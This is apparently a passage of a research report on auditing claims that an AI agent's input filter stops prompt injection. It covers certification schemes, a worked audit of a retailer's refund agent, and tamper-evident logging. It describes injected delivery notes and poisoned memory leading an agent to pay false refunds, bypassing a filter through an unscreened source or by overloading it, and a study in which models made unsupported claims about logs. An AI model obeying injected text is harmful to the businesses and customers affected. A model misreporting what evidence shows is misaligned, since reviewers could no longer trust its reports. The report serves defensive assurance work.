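ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and accredited bodies can certify organisations against it. Zeltser points out that the standard concerns the management system rather than an agent's behaviour. Certification could show that the retailer has a process for identifying AI risks and assigning them to people. The retailer might commission attacks on its agent as part of that process, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether it did.

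#### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in version 1.1. The Alliance lists prompt injection among the threats that the matrix's model security section addresses (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

AIS-09, "Input Validation", is the control closest to a sanitising claim. It requires an organisation to "validate, filter, modify or block" adversarial input as necessary, in line with its own policies and the law. Someone who read only that requirement could conclude that any filter was enough.

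The accompanying guidelines for auditors go much further. For companies that build AI applications, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to confirm that there is periodic red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, that the company acts on the findings, and that it regularly reviews how well its input validation works. Under a separate control on application testing, auditors should also check that security tests cover prompt injection. The guidelines for organisations that deploy AI add that the tests should reflect the organisation's own applications and that it should track the filter's effectiveness with defined metrics.

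A supplier that claims to meet AIS-09 could therefore mean either that it has a filter or that an auditor followed all of these guidelines. The guidelines also set no maximum attack success rate, so a company could test regularly, find that attackers often succeed, improve the filter a little and still satisfy much of the list.

#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has the most explicit testing requirement of the four. AIUC's filing reproduces the release of 15 July 2026, which separates what a control "should" include from what it "may" include. Under control B001, organisations should carry out comprehensive adversarial testing, such as prompt injection assessments, at least quarterly and assign someone to fix what the tests find. Control B002 calls for monitoring that detects attempted injections, with quarterly reviews to keep it effective.

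The treatment of input filters is weaker. Under control B005, an organisation should put automated moderation tools in front of the model, but measuring their performance, including missed attacks and false alarms, is only something it "may" do. myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering* reproduces an earlier release in which the control was optional. The typical core evidence in that release was a screenshot of the filter's settings, and a report on the filter's performance was supplementary.

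An agent could therefore be tested with attacks every quarter without anyone measuring what its filter contributed. This may matter little to the retailer's customers, who care whether the whole agent can be fooled, but it matters a great deal to a supplier advertising the filter. B001 also sets no maximum success rate for the attacks and does not require testers to adapt them to the filter, so a customer has to read the test report to find out how hard the testers tried.

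That report may be hard to get. Control B003 says organisations should limit what they disclose publicly about their AI systems, including performance metrics, in case the details help attackers. This is reasonable, but it means a buyer may need to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the figures behind the certificate.

#### Product tests

Outside these schemes, a buyer may be able to use an independent test of the filter itself. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan for AI security products that covers input security, output security and false positives. Results from such a test would be better evidence than the vendor's own benchmark, but they would describe the product in a laboratory, and the retailer might use different settings or forget to connect one of its data sources.

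### A worked file: "all untrusted input is sanitised"

Suppose the retailer makes this claim about its refund agent for the first half of the year, and a reviewer tests the claim against published criteria. For the claim to hold, the filter must cover every source of untrusted text, have run throughout the period, and stop injections. The retailer must also know what could go wrong if an attack gets through. All the figures in this example are invented.

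| Part of the claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | What strong evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A policy that says all input is screened | A full list of sources, checked against the code and confirmed by sending a harmless test text through each one | Text from these sources goes to the filter |
| Operation | A screenshot of the settings on one day | Complete records for the period, compared with the number of texts the model read | The filter ran on this share of the texts |
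| Effect | The vendor's detection rate on its own benchmark | Independent adaptive attacks on the retailer's agent, with and without the filter, and a false positive rate from the retailer's own mail | The filter reduced successful attacks by this much in this test |
| Residual risk | An entry in a risk register that says "low" | A list of what a fooled agent could do, tests of the software's limits and a named manager's decision | These losses have a known limit, and someone with authority has accepted them |

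#### Coverage

The retailer's documents list customers' messages and attachments, and suppliers' product pages, as untrusted. Auditors who follow the AI Controls Matrix guidelines on logging check both direct input from users and indirect input from other services. The reviewer applies the same test here by comparing the retailer's list with the code, and finds that the agent also reads couriers' delivery notes. A harmless test note reaches the model without passing through the filter.

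The word "all" is therefore wrong, however good the filter is. The reviewer can conclude that the filter covers three of the four known sources, and should ask who is responsible for updating the list of sources when the agent gets a new tool.

#### Operation

The model processed 412,000 texts from the three covered sources between January and June, and the filter scored 409,500 of them. The 2,500 unscored texts all date from one afternoon in March. An engineer explains that the filter's service was down and that the application let messages through so that customers would not have to wait.

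The reviewer can conclude that the filter ran on 99.4% of the texts it should have screened, provided the records are complete and unaltered. A screenshot taken in June would have missed the failure in March. The failure also suggests that an attacker who can overload the filter may be able to switch it off. The retailer could change the application to hold messages until the filter recovers, but this would slow replies.

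#### Effect

The vendor reports a 99% detection rate from internal tests. This figure is evidence that the filter can recognise some injections, but the reviewer doesn't know which ones or whether the attackers could adapt. Following the guidelines for AIS-09, the reviewer looks for red teaming that reflects the retailer's own business and finds a report from an independent firm.

The firm tried to obtain false refunds in 40 scenarios, with up to 50 attempts at each, and revised its messages after each failure. It succeeded in 26 scenarios without the filter and in 17 with it. It also ran 1,000 ordinary complaints through the filter, which wrongly flagged 6.

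In this test, attackers succeeded in about a third fewer scenarios when the filter was on, and the filter caused few false alarms. The reviewer can say that the filter makes attacks harder, but not that the input is "sanitised", because attackers still succeeded in 17 scenarios. The firm also sent its attacks only through the complaint form, so its results do not apply to delivery notes, which an attacker could use to bypass the filter.

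#### Residual risk

The risk register rates prompt injection as "low" and gives no reason. AIUC's filing includes a closely matching hypothetical example, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence there includes the settings that restrict the payment tool, transaction limits, records of the tool's use and an independent test that attempts forbidden actions. The example also includes a record of the decision, with the findings, the remaining risk and the conditions of approval.

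The retailer's software limits each refund to £100 and the total of automatic refunds to £2,000 a day. The reviewer asks a tester to assume that a prompt injection has succeeded and to enter the refund commands directly. The software refuses every refund that would exceed either limit. A named manager has accepted in writing a possible loss of £2,000 a day, so this part of the file is strong.

But the agent can also look up customers' addresses, and none of the documents cover what happens if it gives them to a stranger. The manager has accepted the financial risk, but nobody has assessed the privacy risk. The reviewer can conclude that there is a known limit on refund losses but not on the harm from disclosing addresses.

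#### What the retailer can claim

The retailer could replace its original sentence, which the file does not support, with a longer one that the file does support: "From January to June, our filter screened 99.4% of customers' messages, attachments and supplier pages. In an independent test of 40 scenarios, it reduced the number in which attackers obtained false refunds from 26 to 17. Our software limits automatic refunds to £2,000 a day." The retailer would also have to disclose the unscreened delivery notes and the missing assessment of data leaks, or fix both gaps before making the claim.

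Whether the control is adequate depends on how much risk the retailer will tolerate. In AIUC's example, the organisation that runs the agent makes that decision, not the assessor. A retailer might accept the refund risk but remove the agent's access to addresses until it has assessed the risk of that access.

### Does certification reward paperwork?

A sceptic could say that most of this effort produces documents, and that companies learn which screenshots and policies satisfy an auditor and collect those instead of making their agents harder to fool. The evidence for AIUC-1's filter control supports this complaint, because a screenshot of a settings page would look the same whether the filter stopped nearly every attack or almost none. Zeltser also finds that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls, though the examples concern safety and effects on society, not prompt injection.

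Incentives add to the problem. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified weak agents. That gives them some reason to be strict, but only about harms that lead to claims. A leaked address may not lead to a claim, because the customer may never find out which agent leaked it.

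AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could give many organisations the same false confidence.

The best argument for certification is that it forces a supplier to be specific. An auditor has to know which agent to examine, over what dates and against which criteria, and someone at the company has to be responsible for each control. Without these specifics, an outsider has little to check. In the worked file, the reviewer could find the unscreened delivery notes only because the retailer had written a list of sources to compare with the code.

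A certificate is useful only if its scope is precise. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, because a certificate for "the agent" may not apply to the product they use. AIUC also distinguishes certification from assurance. A certificate ordinarily shows that something meets specified criteria, while assurance for a particular deployment considers whether its controls are well designed and work in practice. A good certificate can save a reviewer a lot of work on coverage, operation and responsibility, but the reviewer still needs the test results to judge the filter's effect on attackers.

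### How soon a test report goes out of date

A test report describes one configuration on the dates of the test. AIUC recommends reassessment after any material change, including a new model or version, different safety settings, revised instructions, new sources of text, new tools and changes to the safeguards. A retailer that replaces its model can't assume that the earlier attack success rate still applies, even if the filter is the same. Anthropic's input screening, for example, helped some models much more than others.

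After a change, AIUC generally prefers to retest only what the change could affect, as long as the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. If the retailer updates only the filter, a quick check should confirm that its daily refund cap still works as before. The 17 successful scenarios need retesting, because the new version may stop some of those attacks and let through others that the old one caught.

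Fixed schedules can leave long gaps between assessments. The AI Controls Matrix requires an independent assessment at least annually and after significant changes. Under its guidelines, auditors should ask how an organisation keeps its assurance current when a supplier updates or retrains a model. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests between annual audits. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. But if a vendor updates its classifier every month, four tests a year cover at most four of the twelve versions. The retailer can retest after an update only if the vendor discloses the change.

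A report can become outdated even when the retailer changes nothing. AIUC treats a change in the threat environment as a reason to reassess, and a stronger attacker can suddenly make an old result misleading, as one did in Anthropic's September coding tests.

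## What audit records can and cannot show

Between tests, a reviewer has to rely on audit records, which the system keeps while it runs so that someone else can later check what it received, decided and did. Good records can establish what happened in a single disputed case. They are much weaker evidence of how well an input filter works, because an attack that the filter missed looks like a harmless message in the log.

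### Reconstructing one refund

Suppose the retailer's agent refunds £100 in August for a parcel that arrived safely, and a reviewer asks in October how that happened. David C suggests logging the full input, output and tool use. With those logs, the reviewer could answer part of the question, but would need a few more items to answer the rest.

| What to record | In the refund case | What it lets the reviewer settle |
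|---|---|---|
| The input and its source | The delivery note's text, the courier it came from and the time | Whether an outsider wrote the instruction |
| What the filter did | Its score, and any text it removed | Whether the filter checked the note, and what the model then read |
| Versions | The filter, its threshold, the model and the developer's instructions | Which test results apply to this case |
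| The model's output | A request to refund £100 | Whether the model asked for the refund |
| The tool call | The exact command the software ran | Whether the software did what the model asked |
| Any approval | Who approved it, when, and what the screen showed them | Whether a person agreed to this refund or to something else |
| The resulting state | The payment reference and the order's new status | Whether the money left |

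The text an application receives can differ from the text the model reads. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the difference between raw input and its normalised form, which can expose hidden characters. It also recommends logging the source of each document the application retrieves and a fingerprint of its text, so that a later reader can tell whether the document has since changed.

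An action can also change between the model's request and its execution. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system with separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the effect it had. The system doesn't record the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may contain private information. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated investigation, a plain text search for the filter's checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

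### A draft format and its status

There is no agreed format for these records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual submission, and the IETF's status page showed no route to publication as a standard when it listed the first version. The current version is dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and according to its cover text should be cited only as "work in progress". A supplier that says its logs follow "the IETF standard" for agents is therefore referring to a standard that does not exist yet. A separate IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describes an architecture for linking a user's intent to what agents do on the user's behalf, but does not define a log format.

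Sharif's draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. The model's name and a fingerprint of the input are optional. No mandatory field is specifically for the filter's version or the text it removed. For a tool call, the March version requires the tool's name but only a fingerprint of the details sent to it. The retailer could follow the format fully and still log a successful refund without recording the amount, the model or the delivery note that led to it.

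The August version adds a useful field that records whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A record written afterwards can show that a refund went through, but not that any check took place first. If the agent refuses an action or passes it to a human, the draft therefore requires a record before anything runs. For systems classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act, it also requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

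Sharif also asks that the record identify what wrote it, if that was not the agent itself. A model may be wrong about what it read or why it acted, so a record written by the surrounding software is better evidence than the model's own account.

### Hash chains and signatures on a three-entry log

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody has edited the log since August. Most of the proposed systems use hashes for this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In Sharif's draft, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

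previous hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1 in standard form)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The software first puts the entry into a standard form, so that a harmless difference in spacing does not change the result. The log of the refund might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02: filter scores delivery note 0.85, application records an alarm but passes the note | None |
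| 2 | 09:14:05: model requests a £100 refund | 7c1e |
| 3 | 09:14:06: software pays the refund | b240 |

An employee who left the application in alarm-only mode wants to hide the mistake, and changes 0.85 to 0.35.

1. The reviewer computes the hash of entry 1 and gets e93a. Entry 2 contains 7c1e, so someone has altered entry 1.
2. To cover this up, the employee replaces 7c1e with e93a in entry 2. That changes entry 2, whose hash no longer matches the b240 in entry 3.
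3. The employee corrects entry 3 as well. No entry follows it, so every hash in the log now matches and the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

A hash chain therefore exposes a careless change, but not a complete rewrite by someone with access to the whole log.

Digital signatures make the rewrite harder. The software computes a hash of each entry and signs it with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce a new one. The employee can still change 0.85 to 0.35 but cannot sign the altered entry. But in Sharif's draft, the key belongs to the agent. If the employee also runs the agent's server, they may be able to use the key to sign all three entries again.

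The remedy is to give someone outside the company a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor received the hash of entry 3 on the evening of the refund, no rewritten version of the log would match it. The draft supports this with an optional timestamp from an outside service.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no entry follows it. It never caught a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and shows them to different people. Adding a combined hash for every batch of 100 events caught changes to the last entry too. Publishing those hashes on a public blockchain caught every fork, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Someone who takes over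 the server can still rewrite the events since the last published batch, up to 100 seconds' worth at one event per second.

### Events that never reach the log

All these methods protect only entries that exist. If the builder never connected delivery notes to the filter, the log has no entry for a filter check on the note, but the log's hashes and signatures are still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If an action bypasses the recorder, nobody can discover this from the log alone.

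The reviewer can look for missing events by comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps. If the retailer's bank paid 412 automatic refunds in August and the log contains 409, three refunds are missing from the log. This check works for payments because the bank counts them independently, but it works less well for messages that the agent only read, which may leave no trace anywhere else.

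Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future work could use special hardware to prove to an outsider that the software handling every tool call is an unmodified, published version. This would stop an operator from secretly switching off the recording. An action that bypassed that software would still go unrecorded.

An attacker might undermine an audit record by steering an agent towards a channel that nobody logs, or by flooding the log with events. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists both as open problems.

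### What the prototypes have shown

Recording tool calls does not have to slow an agent down much. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report testing Aegis, their own software for checking each tool call before it runs. Aegis added about 8 milliseconds to a typical call and produced signed, hash-chained records of the tool's name, the details sent, the output and the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

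The 48 attacks were a static test, so the result doesn't show how well Aegis would resist an attacker who adapts. The evidence on recording is stronger, since it depends much less on who is attacking. But when one agent had passed work to another, the records covered only part of the chain of responsibility. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited a deployed system.

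Shah and Kathrotia describe three possible results when a reviewer checks a rule such as "refunds above £50 need an employee's approval" against the records: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the result is always the third, however many entries the log contains. They cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

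Shah and Kathrotia's own paper, from November 2026, covers steps that most logs don't record at all. Besides running tools, the software around a model loads documents into the prompt, shortens long conversations, saves notes to the agent's memory and restores earlier states after an error. Shah and Kathrotia call each of these steps an audit point and specify what to record, including the source of the text and how far the system trusts it.

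For example, the agent might read a malicious delivery note in June, save part of it to memory as a note about the customer, and pay a false refund in August because of what it saved. A log of tool calls would show the August refund with no suspicious message near it. With a record of what went into memory and where it came from, the reviewer could trace the refund to the June delivery note.

They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. The faults included injected instructions with a forged source, approvals that the agent used twice, and notes that lost the label marking them as untrusted.

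| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard monitoring records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Audit points, without using a model to check | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Audit points, full version | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full version traced only 48.3% of faulty runs to the right step when it lacked the records that link each piece of text to its source. These extra records took up about half a kilobyte each and took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

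Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, so it isn't surprising that the fields caught nearly all the faults. The 98.3% figure is a poor guide to how a deployed agent would do, and they say that tests on live systems are still to come. The low figures for ordinary logs are more informative. A log of tool calls missed 100 of the 120 faulty runs because it did not cover the steps that contained the evidence.

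### Why a log of blocked messages does not show the misses

Suppose the retailer's filter blocked 300 messages in August, all of them real attacks. If outsiders sent 310 attacks, the filter missed 10, and if they sent 3,000, it missed 2,700. The log of blocked messages is the same in both cases. If the number of blocked messages falls to 100 in September, attackers may have given up, or they may have found wording that gets through.

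Keeping the messages that passed the filter is better, because any missed attacks are among them. But nothing marks them as attacks, so the retailer needs evidence other than the filter's decisions to identify them.

| Record | Misses it can reveal | Misses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Attacks that got past the filter in a test, where the testers know which texts were attacks | Attacks the testers did not think of |
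| Incident reports and complaints | Attacks that harmed someone who noticed | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |
| Later checks of actions | Refunds for parcels that the courier recorded as delivered | Harm with nothing to compare it to, such as a misleading summary |
| Old messages, scored again by a newer filter | Attacks that only the newer filter recognises | Attacks that both filters miss |
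| A random sample of passed messages | Any kind of attack a careful reader can recognise | Most rare attacks, unless the sample is very large |

Random sampling is inefficient when attacks are rare. If 20 of 100,000 passed messages contain an injection, an employee who reads a random 500 of the 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

Checking actions takes less work because there are fewer of them. The retailer could compare all 412 refunds with the courier's records in an afternoon, and this would find false refunds however the attacker worded the message. Refund requests that the software refused for exceeding the limit are also worth investigating. If one came from an injection that the filter had passed, the retailer has found a filter failure without losing any money.

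These checks can set an upper limit on the filter's real detection rate. Suppose the retailer traces six false refunds in August to injected messages that passed the filter. The filter then missed at least six attacks and caught at most 300, so it detected at most 300 of 306, or about 98%. Any further misses or any false alarms among the 300 would lower that figure. A supplier's claim of 99% would therefore be wrong for this retailer in August. If the checks had found no false refunds, the retailer still could not conclude that the filter had caught every attack, because an injection that passes the filter may fail or do harm that a refund check cannot find.

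All of this depends on being able to trace a refund to the message that caused it. A retailer that keeps only blocked messages will find the false refunds but cannot tell whether an injection, a lying customer or a mistake caused them.

### When a correct answer is still a guess

Logs are long, so reviewers will probably ask language models to read them. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models claim only what a log supports. They took 64 cases from saved runs of a simulated banking agent. In one, the agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it. The agent also noted which input it was relying on with a label such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a record in the log.

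The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the account number had appeared before the payment, and which of those records the agent had cited. They then withheld the table. The first answer was still in the log, and Sonnet got it right in all 64 cases. In 28 cases the second answer depended on the missing table, so the only justified response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet gave that response in two of these cases and made an unsupported claim in the other 26.

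Of those 26 claims, 22 matched the full log, which the model had not seen. Someone who checked the claims against the log would count these 22 as successes, but they were guesses. Such guesses are most likely to be wrong when several documents contain the same account number, which is also when a reviewer most needs to know which document the agent used.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, declined in 7 of the 28 cases and made unsupported claims in 21. In 11 cases both models made the same unsupported claim, which happened to be correct, so asking a second model for confirmation would have added false confidence. With the table restored, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes with the table and declined whenever it was missing. For questions like these, a reviewer should use such a program and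 keep the table with the log.

The study covers one simulated bank and only 13 different tasks. Yun and colleagues themselves removed the tables, so the results do not show how often real logs lack such links. No human investigators took part, and people might guess just as readily.

The log can also lack the necessary evidence. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether models can spot actions that advance an attack, using logs from two coding agents. The test excludes 17 of one agent's 1,809 actions because the log had not preserved enough of the resulting state to verify what happened to a file.

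The 17 undecidable actions were less than 1% of the total, but the researchers had labelled 14 of them as advancing an attack. They dropped 2.4% of all attack-advancing actions and only 0.2% of the others. The numbers are small, and another agent might have different gaps. Still, a reviewer who leaves undecidable cases out of the total should report how many there were and what they involved, since they may include a large share of the harmful ones.

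A model that audits a complete log is also reading untrusted input, because the log contains delivery notes, emails and web pages that outsiders wrote. Liu and colleagues accept that such text could mislead their auditing model into passing a harmful action or blocking a harmless one, but they have not measured how often it would. Their software checks that every passage the model quotes is in the log. This stops the model from relying on invented evidence, but the model can still misjudge a genuine quotation. Shah and Kathrotia suggest leaving as many checks as possible to ordinary software and recording what the checking model read and answered, so that a person can review it later.

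### Privacy, retention and the EU AI Act

A log detailed enough to explain every refund also contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, so keeping it creates another way for that data to be stolen. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the EU data protection principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need, but they do not offer a solution.

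Logging hashes instead of the text can reduce the conflict. Sharif's draft does this and keeps raw personal data out of the records. If the retailer still has the delivery note in its mailbox, the reviewer can compute the note's hash and confirm that it is the text the agent received. But if the note is gone, the reviewer can't recover it from the hash or run a newer filter on it, so the retailer would lose one of its few ways of finding attacks that earlier filters missed.

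Hashes also protect short, predictable data badly. Someone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number until one matches. For fixed identifiers in the log, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

The retailer could instead encrypt the text and store it separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. To erase an event, the retailer destroys its key and also destroys or replaces the batch key from which the system derived it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the country and on what the remaining records reveal.

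How long to keep the text depends partly on the agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia argue that if part of a conversation goes into memory, the organisation must keep that conversation for as long as the memory lasts. If the retailer deleted delivery notes after 30 days but let the agent keep its notes about customers for a year, the reviewer in October could trace the August refund only as far as a note in the agent's memory. Deleting the agent's notes on the same schedule would solve this and leave less personal data to protect, though the agent would forget things that customers expect it to know.

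Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. The Act's high-risk duties, including this one, would normally cover the recruiter's CV software but not the retailer's refund agent. Sharif's August draft still gives August 2026 as the start date, although the EU had already postponed these duties. For now, a buyer who wants signed records, or any record of what the filter removed, has to ask for them in the contract.
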